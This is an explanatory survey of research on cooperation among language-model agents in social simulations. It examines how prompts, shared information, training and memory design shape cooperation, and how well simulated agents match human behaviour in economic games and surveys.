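A simulation can also make cooperation easier by giving agents knowledge that real people wouldn't have. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared three ways of simulating a conversation between two characters with private goals:

- **Script:** one model knows both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation at once.
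- **Agents:** each character has its own agent, which knows only what that character would know.
- **Mindreaders:** each character has its own agent, but both agents know everything.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B each generated 450 conversations per method, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals. Overall, the separate agents with private information did worst.

In a task that involved haggling, a seller might want $100 for an antique chair while the buyer secretly aims to pay $80. Scripted characters reached a deal in 94% of conversations, compared with 30% for separate agents, which tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely. In another task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. The friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts on average, compared with 39% of the way through conversations between separate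 agents. The model writing the scripts already had the answer and wrote it in as a character's "guess".

The mindreaders help explain these differences. In the search for a mutual friend, they did about as well as the scripts, so shared information made the difference. In haggling, they did significantly worse than the scripts, even though they knew each other's limits. The high number of scripted deals therefore seems to come mostly from having a single author, who can make both sides agree.

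Training can also teach agents this habit of agreeing without teaching them how to find things out. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on scripted conversations, separate agents running on the new model made deals 93% of the time but barely improved at finding a mutual friend.

Simulations that use this method can be hard to identify. The paper on Smallville describes generating conversations one line at a time from each speaker's memories, but Zhou and colleagues found that the initial code used the script method. Some of the agreeableness in Smallville could therefore have come from the script method as well as from instruction tuning. The study has no human negotiators for comparison, however, so it can't show whether 94% or 30% is closer to the rate at which people would agree.

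Designers can affect cooperation with much less information than this. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), cooperation tended to decline over ten rounds. It stopped declining when 10% of the group were planted cooperators, and it rose when the share was 20%. Making everyone's behaviour public had a similar effect to planting 10%. Public behaviour is reasonable to study, since people also behave better when others are watching, but if an experiment always shows agents what everyone did, as GovSim does after each harvest, some of their restraint may depend on that feature.

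### Telling agents who likes whom

Personas often mention relationships, and team roles imply them. For example, a reviewer should be sceptical of a programmer's work, and teammates should be on good terms. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information matters. They call it a relational prior, meaning a statement in the prompt about how two agents regard each other before they have met.

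Each statement described how favourably two agents viewed each other (attitude), how far they believed each other (trust), or how they responded to each other's proposals (influence). Each relationship was positive or negative, and every agent could see all of them. Everything else stayed the same, including who could speak and what information they received.

Shen and colleagues first tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B in GovSim's fishery. They combined GovSim's measures into one score that mainly reflected how long the fish lasted and how little the agents overfished. With three agents, 10 of the 12 combinations of model and relationship scored clearly higher when all relationships were positive than when all were negative.

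Compared with not mentioning relationships in the prompt, describing them as positive made little difference to GPT-4.1, and it helped GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen in some cases but hurt them in others. The results also depended on which pairs of agents had a stated relationship. For five Llama agents with positive influence, the gain was 41.0 points when the stated relationships formed a chain, 27.2 when they formed a star around one agent and 0.3 when they formed a tree.

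A statement that all relationships were neutral produced a lower score than saying nothing in 11 of the 12 combinations with three agents. A researcher who adds such a sentence to avoid influencing the agents may therefore make them less cooperative.

The second experiment shows why agreement is a poor measure of cooperation. Three agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions, read one another's answers and had two chances to revise their own. In a team of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B, the share of disagreements that ended in unanimous agreement rose from 33.8% to 76.9% when the prompt described the agents' influence on one another as positive instead of negative. But the share of these agreements that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. The team ended up unanimously wrong on 32.0% of the questions on which it had first disagreed, compared with 11.2% with the negative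 description.

The more agreeable team was not the more cooperative one by the definition used here, because the agents gave up nothing by changing an answer. An outside observer might still see it as more cooperative. Studies that count friendly messages or shared decisions as signs of cooperation have the same problem.

### Does training make agents agreeable?

Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning had made Smallville's agents too cooperative. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with the version its developers later trained as an assistant.

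*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did so for seven families of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each family, they tested the base model, a version trained on examples of good answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. The table shows how often the models cooperated in five of the games when they could see the last 40 rounds and the payoffs were at the setting most favourable to cooperation.

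| Game | Base model | After training on examples | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Paying to benefit others | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Volunteering for a job that only one player needs to do | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

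Training as an assistant reduced cooperation in all of these games, the opposite of what the explanation for Smallville would suggest. Longer histories also reduced cooperation more in trained models. When the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after further training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a trained model may stop cooperating when its partner defects and be slow to start again, so that each defection leads to more.

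The base models' higher cooperation rates don't necessarily reflect goodwill. In the game where players pay to benefit others, base models cooperated 52.9% to 54.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, however large the benefit was. The instruction-tuned models cooperated less but responded more to the payoffs in most games, so some of the cooperation lost in tuning may have come from choices that ignored the payoffs.

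When models decided only once whether to pay into the common fund, the versions with further training cooperated 8.6 points more than those trained only on examples, but this advantage disappeared in repeated play. Although the results differed widely between model families, they suggest that a model can cooperate in a one-question test and not continue to do so over repeated rounds.

The difference between first moves and later ones also appears in a study of prediction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its trained version, predicted 10,050 choices people had made in games with several rounds. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the trained version in 22. In games with one round, the trained version predicted better in 57 comparisons and the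 base model in 14.

Even within a long game, the trained models predicted people's behaviour better only at first. In bargaining, they won 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but only 4 of 86 from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a *normative bias*, meaning that training teaches models what people approve of, whereas people who have been playing for a while also bluff and retaliate. The study measures predictions, not the models' own play, but a model that predicts proper behaviour may well portray people that way in a simulation.

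The type of training matters too. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma and 96% in a public goods game, while the reasoning model o1 cooperated only 16% and 20% of the time. Both models were trained as assistants, so assistant training alone can't explain high cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also saw low contributions from o1, though not every reasoning model behaves this way.

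Instruction tuning therefore probably explains agreeable manners and some generous first moves better than sustained sacrifice. It may be why Isabella welcomed a Shakespeare reading at her party, which required no sacrifice from her, but it is a less convincing general explanation for why agents leave fish in a lake. Outsiders also can't compare the base and tuned versions of many of the models that did best in GovSim, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, because their developers haven't released the base versions.

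### Cooperation without being told

In defence of this research, neutral prompts sometimes produce cooperation too. The audit's judges found no steering in more than half of the shared-resource studies with usable prompts. Piatti and colleagues tried to word GovSim neutrally, and in Curvo and colleagues' reruns some groups kept the fishery going all year without the hint. The naming game is a stronger example because its prompt doesn't mention a group, though its critics and defenders still disagree about what was in the models' training data.

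*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows why such wording needs care. Its agents play a social dilemma once, with instructions to maximise their own points, and learn how similarly they and the other player reason. This information can lead them to cooperate. If two players are likely to reach the same decision, each has grounds to cooperate, because both do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

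The researchers abandoned their first wording because models interpreted "similar" differently. The final version refers to how the players reason when facing the same problem, and adds that each is still "independently trying to maximize" its own points. Without that reminder, agents might have taken the statement as a request to coordinate. The cooperation still depends on information the designers supplied, but the agents have to work out for themselves why it matters.

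A neutral prompt rules out only one of the four sources of cooperation. The shared-resource studies did comparatively well at avoiding steering, but recent models could easily recognise nine out of ten of them.

### People learn to cooperate too

Another reply is that the critics hold agents to a standard that people would fail. Parents teach children to share, and schools and laws reinforce the lesson, but people don't usually call an adult's cooperation fake just because it began with instruction. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe how people learn by observing, imitating and interacting with others, while approval and exclusion strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. If a learned disposition can be genuine, a model's training doesn't make its cooperation an illusion.

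Human experiments have some of the same problems. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites 1959 work by the psychologist Martin Orne, who found an expected effect only among participants who could say what the experimenter was trying to show.

The comparison with people is a fair defence of the agents, but it doesn't support every claim about them. To call a behaviour emergent is to say something about where it came from. If a researcher brought together 25 people raised in the same generous household, their kindness would be real, but the researcher couldn't say that it had developed during the experiment. Orne's findings support the critics here, because psychologists responded to such results by hiding the purpose of their experiments and adding control groups, rather than dismissing the problem because everyone had it.

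### Why the sources can't simply be added up

In the interactionist view of Ferrarotti and colleagues, what agents bring with them and the situation they are in produce group behaviour together. They describe a group of learning agents with two equations, which in slightly simplified form are:

hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))

(d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1)) = φ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t))

Here hᵢ is the internal state of agent i, eᵢ is what it observes in its environment and dᵢ is what it learns from the others. The function fᵢ determines how the agent responds, and φ determines what each agent learns from all the agents' current states. In a fishery, φ would include the rule that everyone sees everyone else's catch. Training largely shapes fᵢ, while the experiment's designer largely controls φ and the environment. Each agent's response becomes part of what the others respond to in the next round, so the effects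 of training and design become mixed.

In *Coopshift*, a longer visible history hardly changed average cooperation in base models but clearly reduced it in trained ones. There is no single answer to how much of the decline was due to the longer history, because the effects of history length and training depend on each other. The effect of relational priors also depends on the model, since the same friendly sentence helped one model and harmed another.

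This is a good reason not to expect an overall figure, such as "60% of the cooperation came from the prompt". Researchers can still study the separate sources of cooperation. In the audit, for example, they removed one sentence about confirmation bias and measured its effect on those agents quite precisely. The interactionist view would be unhelpful if researchers used it to avoid such tests on the grounds that everything depends on everything else.

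This suggests that researchers should test every combination of the factors they change. For GovSim, they could run a base model and its trained version, each with and without conversation, and each with the original story and a disguised one. The eight resulting versions would form four pairs, each differing only in whether the agents can talk.

If conversation helped in all four pairs, it would be a robust cause of cooperation. If it helped only the trained model in the familiar story, cooperation would also depend on training and on the model recognising the story.

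## Do agent societies behave like human groups?

Agents that cooperate only because of their training could still be useful to social scientists if they cooperated the way people do. Social scientists could then test a fishing quota or a tax on simulated people before trying it on real ones. How closely the agents have to match people depends on what the researchers want to learn.

### Three levels of resemblance

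At the lowest level, a simulation looks plausible, meaning that observers find the agents' writing believable. This is weak evidence that agents behave like people, because language models are very good at producing plausible text whatever an agent decides. In Smallville, the agents' interview answers were ranked as more believable than those of crowdworkers. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers mostly check agents for consistent role-play and natural conversation, whereas a scientific simulation needs faithful decisions.

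At the next level, agents and people produce the same averages, such as the same mean contribution to a common fund. This is less likely to happen by accident, but very different groups can have the same average. Suppose there are two groups of ten people, and each person has 20 tokens. In the first group, everyone contributes 10. In the second, five people contribute 20 and five contribute nothing. Both groups average 10 tokens, but if the five contributors stop giving once they see that the others gave nothing, the second group's average drops to zero, while the first group may carry on as before.

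At the highest level of match, agents respond to changes as people do, and for the same reasons. Researchers need this kind of match to predict the effect of a new rule, because averages measured before the rule may no longer apply. The reasons matter because an agent trained on accounts of an experiment might reproduce every published response to it and still behave differently from people in a situation nobody has written about.

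### How researchers check their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg searched for studies that try to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. They found 35, not counting frameworks such as CAMEL and MetaGPT. The table shows the main ways these studies checked their results. Some used more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 35.

| Main check | Studies | Example |
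|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 | Crowdworkers rate how believable the agents are |
| Comparison with a well-known social pattern | 14 | False political news spreads faster than other false news |
| Comparison with human data | 12 | Agents' purchases resemble those of real customers |
| Comparison with other simulations | 2 | A new model produces dynamics like an older one's |
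| Internal consistency | 1 | The result survives changes to the settings |

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main evidence. In the weakest cases, a language model judged whether its own output was plausible.

Larooij and Törnberg also say that a check should at least fit the simulation's purpose, use human data or a preregistered experimental benchmark, and cover several runs. They do not count how many studies met this standard, but they conclude that even studies with objective measures and human data rarely showed that their models were accurate enough for their purpose. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), was harsher and concluded that even the most rigorous checks fell short. Only one person classified the studies, so the exact counts depend on that person's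 judgement.

Researchers often checked the wrong aspect of their simulations. For example, a simulation of how a recommendation algorithm affects social media users should reproduce what people share and whom they follow. Showing that the agents' posts sound real doesn't help much. Most of the studies audited in *The PIMMUR Principles* also didn't compare their simulations with data about people.

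Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run, partly because of the cost. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents that each have ten interactions in each of 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run costs about $5 with GPT-4.1 nano and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the small model and $100,000 with the larger one. (The review gives half a million dollars for the larger model, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

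Language models make validation harder because they are opaque, variable, prone to stereotypes and trained on the research literature. They can also behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training text, which is a problem because societies with no historical precedent are among the things researchers most want to simulate. Schelling could do without survey data because his model was simple. Generative agents are more complex, so they need more evidence that they behave like people.

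### People and agents in the same games

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made an unusually direct comparison by repeating a large human experiment with LLM agents. In the original experiment, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. In the other, 604 players had between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

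The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the grid, and cooperation varied widely between them. They continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation rate was closest to the human average. The table shows how often players cooperated, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
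| Uneven, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' averages were within about nine percentage points of the human averages. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and with fixed neighbours the shape of the network made little difference. But in three of the four conditions, the agents differed from one another less than half as much as people did. In the fourth, the uneven network with fixed neighbours, some of the variation may have come from the agents' different positions in the network rather than differences in how they made decisions.

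The agents also adjusted to their neighbours' choices differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, since some of the human participants may have done so. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, this raised the correlation between the human and simulated groups' round-to-round changes from 0.15 to 0.34. The agents' responses to their neighbours still differed from people's.

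Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar difference in their public goods game. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, close to the 18.3 people contributed in an earlier experiment. However, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while the chat models punished at most half as often as they rewarded. Making rewards more expensive might therefore reduce cooperation more among the agents than among people.

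### Gossip, exclusion and discussion

Cross, Haber and Yamins, in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), compared how people and agents respond when the rules change. They used Concordia and GPT-4o to repeat a 2014 public goods experiment. Players in groups of four each received ten points per round, and the fund doubled contributions. Players changed groups after every round.

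The experiment had three versions. In the basic game, players could not pass on information about other players. In the gossip version, players could send a note about someone to that person's next group. In the exclusion version, they could also vote to keep someone out for a round.

Cross and colleagues started with a simple agent and added components when its behaviour did not match people's. The table compares an agent that had a persona and thought about other players' minds with one also prompted to think strategically about its long-term earnings.

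| What people did | Persona and thinking about others | With the strategy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more with gossip than in the basic game | Yes | Yes |
| Gave more with exclusion than in the basic game | Yes | Yes |
| Gave more with exclusion than with gossip alone | No | Yes |
| Gave more over time with exclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Gave less over time with gossip alone | No | No |
| Gave less over time in the basic game | No | Yes |

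Five matches out of six is a good result, and the same agents also reproduced the main findings of an experiment on punishment by bystanders. But Cross and colleagues chose the components by checking them against the human results, so some of the fit comes from that selection. The comparison also covers only the direction of each effect, not its size. In the basic game, the agents gave less over time only after a prompt encouraged them to think about their own earnings, whereas people did so without such a prompt.

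The researchers then used the agents to make two predictions. When groups could talk before each round of the exclusion game, their average total contribution rose from 35.76 to 38.17 points, out of a maximum of 40. In the bystander experiment, the agents punished selfish behaviour 64.8% of the time when others would know about it and 48.9% when it was private. Both predictions are plausible, but Cross and colleagues did not test either on people, which they say should be the next step.

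### A claim of spontaneous cooperation

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, report that competing agents learned to cooperate without instructions, and that this closely matched human behavioural data. The study mainly used one version of GPT-4. In the first of its three scenarios, 24 players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a dollar. If players tie, each gets a dollar, so everyone wins if they all choose the same number.

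The human benchmark was a New York Times puzzle with 61,140 participants. People and agents both chose 33 most often, with smaller peaks near 0, 22, 50 and 66, so the agents matched the whole human distribution well, not just its average. But this match comes from the version in which agents could not talk, before any cooperation had developed. The agents' choices became more similar after they talked, and Wu and colleagues had no human data for that version. This convergence was also coordination more than cooperation, since the agents gave up nothing by choosing the same number. GPT-4 may also have seen the puzzle, since the newspaper published the results in 2015.

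In the second scenario, two firms set prices repeatedly. Competition should bring the price down to 6, and firms that acted as one would charge 8. Without talking, the agents settled at about 7 after 400 rounds, and with conversation they reached about 8. Wu and colleagues compared the speed with that of learning algorithms, not with human managers. (The customers would presumably not call this cooperation.)

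In the last scenario, 100 agents tried to escape from a room with three exits. After 30 rounds, an average of 92.2 had escaped when they could talk and 88.4 when they couldn't. There was no human data for this scenario. The study provides some evidence that conversation changes what GPT-4 agents do, but little evidence that people would change in the same way.

### Agents based on interviews

Invented personas such as John Lin have no real counterpart, so their choices can't be checked against what a real person would do. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, avoided this problem by building agents of real people. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. For each person, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

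The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers used each person's own consistency as the benchmark. GPT-4o agents matched 68.85% of a person's answers, while people matched 81.25% of their own. The ratio of the two is the widely quoted 85%. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on the same measure.

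In the economic games, where people could earn real money, the average prediction errors of agents given interviews, demographic information or a short self-description did not differ significantly. The games included a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and a game in which one player decides how much to share.

In a 2026 revision, the researchers repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Interview-based agents matched 69.4% of survey answers, almost the same as before, although the researchers had removed 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions. Also giving each agent the person's other survey answers raised accuracy by about three points.

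The games remained a weak spot. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method of prediction | Average error in the games |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Average human choice for every person | 0.28 |
| Agent with demographic information | 0.27 |
| Agent with interview | 0.28 |
| Agent with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks earlier | 0.21 |

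Two hours of conversation therefore did not help the model predict how a particular person would play. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. On average, the agents' choices were also closer to the most profitable ones than people's choices were. Park and colleagues report this failure prominently, even though three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, between the original analyses and the revision.

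### Why the headline accuracy can mislead

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on new material. Each "digital twin" had a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 studies, the paper compared each person with their twin on a total of 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article.

The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. This was only slightly higher than the scores of a model with only demographic information (0.746) and a model with no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people and their twins was about 0.20.

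Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. Suppose nearly everyone strongly supports clean water and strongly opposes higher rents. If an agent gives these answers for every person, its answers will correlate well with each person's across the two questions. But its answers won't show which people support clean water less than others. Peng and colleagues measured how well agents capture such differences between people, which social scientists usually care about.

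The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues reports more favourable results on survey questions. Agents given demographic information agreed with a generic agent 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic agent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Detailed information can therefore make an agent more individual, at least when the new questions cover similar subjects.

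### From accurate individuals to accurate groups

Even very good predictions of individuals can misrepresent a group. Suppose each of 100 people has a 70% chance of contributing to a fund, and nothing distinguishes those who will from those who won't. The best prediction for each person is that they will contribute, which is right 70% of the time. But a simulated group built from these predictions has 100 contributors instead of about 70.

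A program could instead predict "contribute" at random for 70% of the people. It would get the group total about right, but its accuracy for individuals would fall to

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58%. Researchers therefore may have to choose which kind of accuracy they want. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes this trade-off and gives an example of the problem. In one earlier study, digital twins reached 87.7% of the accuracy that people's own consistency allows, yet their answers varied markedly less than people's.

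Interaction adds another difficulty, because one person's choice affects the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this using the example of people who join in only when enough others have. In a group of ten, the first person might contribute unprompted, the second after seeing one contributor, the third after seeing two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten would end up contributing. But if a simulation got nine of them right and made the second person wait for two contributors, only the first would contribute.

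A group average can also look right even if many individual agents are wrong, because their errors can cancel out, as when one agent is too generous and another too selfish. The agents based on interviewed people answered surveys and played games separately rather than as a society, so Larooij and Törnberg left the study out of their review. A direct test would have the interviewed people manage a shared resource together, have their agents do the same, and then change a rule for both groups.

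### Where agents and people tend to differ

Agents often vary less than people do. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players request between 11 and 20 points and get them, plus 20 more if they request exactly one less than their opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people chose a much wider range, with a median of 17. In the bystander experiment by Cross and colleagues, every GPT-4o agent punished selfishness until the researchers gave the agents different personas. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and argues that it should limit what researchers claim about groups.

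Personas can make agents differ from each other in ways that people don't. When Park and colleagues used people's short descriptions of themselves, the agents' answers leaned 15.6 percentage points towards what a model would predict from demographics alone. Agents' attitudes can also follow their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between the two was 0.57 for agents given demographic information, compared with 0.26 for people. Using interviews and survey answers reduced it to 0.38. A simulated town of such agents would probably be more politically divided than a real one.

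Agents are also too polite. Larooij and Törnberg report that agents write longer, more articulate and more respectful messages than people do. Readers often miss the difference, but computer analysis detects it easily. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people and, unlike them, followed the instruction "you need to trust the other player". In the games of the 2026 revision, however, the agents were more calculating than people, so making agents less agreeable in general would not fix both errors.

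Wording can also have a large effect, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found when they renamed the options in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But when Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried three personas and varied the randomness of the output, the results stayed similar.

### Can researchers fix these problems?

Anthis and colleagues argue that the five main problems are tractable: too little diversity, bias in portraying particular groups, excessive eagerness to please, human-like results from non-human mechanisms, and poor performance in new situations. They point out that most studies have used only a few of the available remedies. Researchers could add interviews to prompts, train models on human behaviour, or ask a model to predict people's behaviour as an expert would instead of playing a character.

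Encouraging evidence also comes from a test covering 70 experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted how strongly different treatments would affect people. It scored 91% on an adjusted correlation measure, while ordinary people who made the same predictions scored 84%. GPT-4 was evidently good at judging which treatments would have larger effects.

Results since then support part of their case. On survey questions, the revised study by Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers closed 57% of the gap in variation between agents with demographic information and people. They also reduced the difference in accuracy between political groups from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, the same as the difference in people's own consistency. Further training on human answers helped more. (Michael Bernstein is an author of both papers, so the second isn't an entirely independent test of the first.)

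The evidence that agents behave like people is much weaker for cooperation. Richer personal information did not make predictions in the economic games more accurate, and a much newer model did not solve the problem. Training agents on people's own choices made them too generous instead of too calculating. In the networked Prisoner's Dilemma, even the agents that best matched the human average responded to their neighbours differently than people did. These problems may be solvable, but the results show that better survey answers are a poor guide to progress on cooperation.

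Anthis and colleagues recommend agents only for pilot studies and exploration for now, with more ambitious uses later. Larooij and Törnberg, who are far more critical, also think agents may be most useful for trying out ideas early in a project. They therefore disagree less about what researchers should do now than about what agents will eventually be able to do.

However, even a simulated pilot study can mislead researchers who use it to decide how many people to recruit. In the 2026 revision, agents given interviews and survey answers exaggerated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants a study needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the effect, so this error would make the planned study about 24 times too small. If the true effect required 150 people in each group, researchers relying on the simulation would recruit only about six.

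## Which mechanisms of human cooperation do the agents lack?

A simulated group may cooperate about as much as a human one but for different reasons, and the difference matters most when conditions change. People forget, get hungry, resent being cheated and learn from what happens to them, whereas a typical generative agent consists of a language model, a persona and a store of text.

### Memories that fade

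One of the best-tested accounts of forgetting is part of ACT-R, a theory of the mind that psychologists run as a computer program. Each memory has a base-level activation, B, which rises whenever a person uses the memory and falls between uses:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use, and d is the rate of decay, usually about 0.5. Suppose Ruth thought about her neighbour's broken promise 1, 24 and 72 hours ago. Then B = ln(1 + 0.204 + 0.118), or about 0.28. If she had thought about it only once, an hour ago, B would be ln 1 = 0. (Using seconds instead of hours would lower both values equally.)

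If Ruth doesn't think about the promise for another day, the two values fall to −0.81 and −1.61. ACT-R converts activation into a chance of recall. With a typical amount of noise and a recall threshold of 0, chosen here for illustration, if she had thought about the promise three times, her chance of remembering it falls from 67% to 12%. If she had thought about it once, the chance falls from 50% to 2%. Cues in her surroundings, such as the neighbour's voice, can raise activation again.

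The recency part of Smallville's score depends only on when a memory was last retrieved, so it would be the same for both versions of Ruth's memory. The program also keeps what Park and colleagues call a complete record of an agent's experiences. A memory may be left out of the prompt because others score higher, but it never becomes too weak to retrieve.

Forgetting can help people cooperate, since a single offence fades while repeated ones are remembered. An agent with an intact record may respond to an old betrayal as if it were new. In *Coopshift*, showing trained models a longer history made them cooperate less. This fits the idea, although the experiment cut off old rounds instead of letting them fade. Forgetting also has a drawback, because people forget favours too.

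### Needs, feelings and stakes

A person who gives away food has less to eat, and hunger or tiredness can change what people do even if they never put a goal into words. A simulated agent's motive is often just a sentence in its prompt. For example, the public goods game prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives each player the "sole objective" of maximising its personal score. A loss changes a number in the next prompt but doesn't make the model hungry or tired. Even a threat of death may have little effect, since the GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence AI's town starved within a week.

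Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested how models respond to stakes. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone risks losing all their remaining savings, with a probability the players know. At zero risk, contributing achieves nothing. If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each player keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 36 on average at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk.

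When people played by these rules in an earlier experiment, half the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about as much at zero risk as at higher risks. The researchers then made the wording more neutral and added a statement that only the agent's own cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions out of 40.

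| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The stated goal almost eliminated zero-risk contributions from Claude and Gemini, whereas neutral wording alone had made little difference. But both models contributed the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%. A very cautious person might do this too, so the zero-risk results are stronger evidence that a model isn't responding to the stakes. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to a full share at high risk.

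Designers also represent feelings as text and numbers. In Durupinar (2026), *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, each member of a simulated crowd has a fixed personality and two changing numbers between −1 and 1, one for how pleasant its mood is and one for how aroused it is. Every few seconds, the model proposes new values and the program moves the current ones halfway towards them. If an agent's pleasantness is 0.4 and the model proposes −0.8 after a nearby scream, the new value is −0.2. The program puts this number in the next prompt, so its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

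The evidence is mixed on whether such emotions work as they do in people. Zhang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that emotions affect models' strategic choices much as they affect people's, and that many models have different emotional tendencies from people.

### Caring about fairness

Many people will give up money to avoid an unfair result. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, expressed this as a formula. If player i receives xᵢ in a group of n, that player's satisfaction is

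Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where each sum covers all the other players j. Here αᵢ measures how much the player dislikes having less than others (it is not the fund multiplier from the earlier formula), and βᵢ measures how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is less than 1 and no larger than α, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead.

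Suppose four players each have 20 tokens, and every token put in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. The other three contribute everything. If Ruth does too, everyone ends up with 32 tokens. If she contributes nothing, she gets 44 and the others get 24, so her satisfaction is 44 − 20β. She therefore contributes if β is above 0.6. More generally, a player contributes only if a + β is above 1, where a is the player's own return from each token contributed.

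In this game, one selfish player can cause a group of fair-minded people to stop contributing. Suppose Ruth has β = 0.7 and α = 1, and one of the other three players is purely selfish. If she contributes, she gets 24 tokens while the free-rider gets 44, and her satisfaction is 17.3. If she contributes nothing, her satisfaction is 26.7. The two remaining players face the same choice.

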